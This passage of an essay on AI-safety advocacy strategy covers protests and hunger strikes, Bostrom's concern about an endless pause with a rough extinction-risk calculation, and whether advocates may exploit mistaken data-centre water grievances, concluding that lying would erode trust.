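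Most AI protest so far has been mild. In 2025 a handful of people in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, said he had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. PauseAI and several other groups forbid members from breaking the law. People acting alone, such as the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, are a harder problem because no organisation can control who takes radical action for its cause.

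### Bostrom's fear of too much restraint

Someone can take extinction risk very seriously and still fear that a backlash will go too far. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI. *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, an opinion piece in The Daily Beast, describes him as afraid that he may have helped start a stampede against AI that leaves the world technologically stagnant.

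Bostrom himself has been more measured. In a February 2026 interview with Gulan Media, he said that a backlash "might then slow or halt developments in that field". He mentioned this in passing as a possible consequence, not a prediction, while listing reasons why people might resist giving moral weight to digital minds (AI systems whose interests could matter for their own sake). The case for worrying about such a slowdown appears in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a LessWrong discussion of a 2023 interview, which reports him making much the same point as McAleese, that advanced AI could help prevent other existential risks.

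A rough calculation shows how long a halt would have to last before this argument outweighed the danger from AI. Take the starting risk from the worked example, 14%, and suppose that other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which a safe AI would remove. A halt lasting T years then carries a risk of:

1 − 0.999^T

The cumulative risk is about 9.5% after 100 years and 14% after about 150. If the other dangers came to 0.5% a year, then after 30 years the halt would be as risky as building AI immediately. These figures assume that the AI is completely safe once the halt ends, so they understate the risk of waiting. But a halt of five or ten years looks worthwhile at either rate, provided people use it to make AI much safer. Bostrom's argument is mainly a warning about restraint that nobody can end.

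One reply in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* is that too much caution is easier to correct than too little, because people could change their minds at any time in the next thousand years but could not undo deaths caused by AI. It adds that attitudes have shifted many times in the past century, so a ban is unlikely to last forever. This is a strong argument for accepting some risk of too much caution, though a thousand years would be far too long to wait if other dangers are anywhere near as large as in the calculation.

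Restrictions on AI might still be hard to reverse. Schneider told Leicht that if a government paused AI to protect jobs, it would never end the pause. That seems plausible for a ban on using AI in particular occupations, because the protected workers would vote to keep it. It is less plausible for a pause on frontier research. Leicht pointed out in the same conversation that no politician wants to crash the stock market, so governments are unlikely to impose an indefinite halt in the first place. Advocates who share Bostrom's concern could ask for a pause with a fixed end date, or one that ends when developers pass specified tests.

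### Whether an advocate may use a grievance she thinks is mistaken

Suppose a safety advocate believes that data centres use too little water to matter, but her neighbours are about to block one over its water use. If she also believes that delaying AI would save lives, she might be tempted to encourage them. Cutting the chance of human extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives in expectation, which seems to justify misleading people about water use.

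Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but spends much of his time correcting claims about data centres, thinks she shouldn't. He cites a widely read headline about a data centre "guzzling" water as taps ran dry. The story was about problems during construction, not the building's water use in normal operation. Masley also thinks people would usually accept data centres if they knew the full costs and benefits. That claim goes further than correcting an error about water, and many neighbours would reject it.

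His main argument is that lying would make safety advocates harder to trust. They ask people to believe something strange and frightening that almost nobody can check. If they lie about AI's water use, which people can check, there is little reason to believe them about extinction. He compares them to someone in the 1930s who realises that nuclear weapons are possible. That person would need scientists and governments to argue honestly about an uncertain danger, and using tricks would encourage every other group to do the same.

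Masley also thinks false claims attract the wrong allies. Someone who joins because they believe each chatbot question wastes a bottle of water may also conclude that AI is useless, and then find it hard to believe that it could be dangerous. He says he knows of no safety group using such claims, and that nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

The lie would probably also fail to reduce the risk. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state delays AI by about five to ten hours, even if developers build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. In Gan's model, a month's delay near full speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, so ten hours would lower it by less than 0.03 points. The favourable backlash case in the worked example lowers R by 1.2 points. If being caught in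 the lie made a law with that effect three percentage points less likely to pass, the lie would increase the risk overall. This comparison already favours the lie, because Gan's model starts from a very high chance of catastrophe.

However, advocates don't have to choose between lying and correcting every mistake. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that the populist movement is happening anyway and that broad coalitions require ideological discomfort. It cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with extreme nationalists against Vladimir Putin. An advocate can support a moratorium because she wants slower AI, say so openly, and campaign alongside people worried about AI's water use without repeating their claims.

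It is harder to judge when an advocate may stay silent about a claim she believes is false. Experts who constantly correct people can sound contemptuous, especially when residents also have good reasons to distrust a developer. But if her organisation is gaining members through the claim, staying silent comes close to endorsing it. A reasonable rule is that she should never repeat the claim, should say what she thinks if asked, and should correct the claim when her campaign depends on it.

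An advocate can also choose which true things to emphasise. Sun wrote on jasmi.news that "there are multiple ways to say a true thing", and criticised safety researchers for ignoring how they sound to the public. For example, an advocate can talk to a worried parent about chatbots before mentioning extinction. But she deceives the parent if she hides that she wants a halt to frontier research and lets the parent think the campaign is only about child safety.

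### The facts that divide them

Safety advocates disagree partly about values such as honesty, but much of their disagreement comes from different beliefs about facts. The clearest example is how soon they expect dangerous AI. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which won over the public against powerful economic interests. That campaign took twenty years, from the meeting of its founding committee in 1787 to Parliament's ban in 1807. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 doesn't have that long, and so has to use the anger that already exists or rely on officials who are already worried.

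Beliefs about delay can also change which strategy looks best. Masley thinks the data-centre backlash is neutral or slightly harmful for safety, partly because voters may see a construction ban as the toughest position on AI and lose interest in regulating the models themselves. He says he could be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium along with strict export controls on China. The moratorium now has a prominent supporter in Sanders, who has treated the November results as a reason for a national ban, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), though Trump could veto it.

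The table shows how beliefs about five disputed facts tend to push people towards different strategies. Someone can hold a mixture of these beliefs.

| Disputed fact | Beliefs that favour encouraging hostility or building a coalition | Beliefs that favour expert persuasion or calming hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | Dangerous AI is far enough away for a movement to grow, or so close that only existing anger can stop it | Dangerous AI is a few years away, and officials can act sooner than a new movement can |
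| Value of delay | Researchers would use extra time to make AI much safer, so even a crude delay helps | Delay helps only near the most dangerous stage, or mostly reduces public use while research continues |
| Rivals' behaviour | China would slow down too, because it copies American systems or would sign a treaty | China would continue and use the time to catch up in chips |
| Steerability of movements | Organisers can lead people from jobs and data centres to rules on frontier AI | Other causes will take over, and people will accept cheaper electricity or a ban on deployment |
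| Trust in governments | Officials won't resist the industry unless voters force them to | Officials can write good rules if experts advise them, and angry voters would push them into bad ones |
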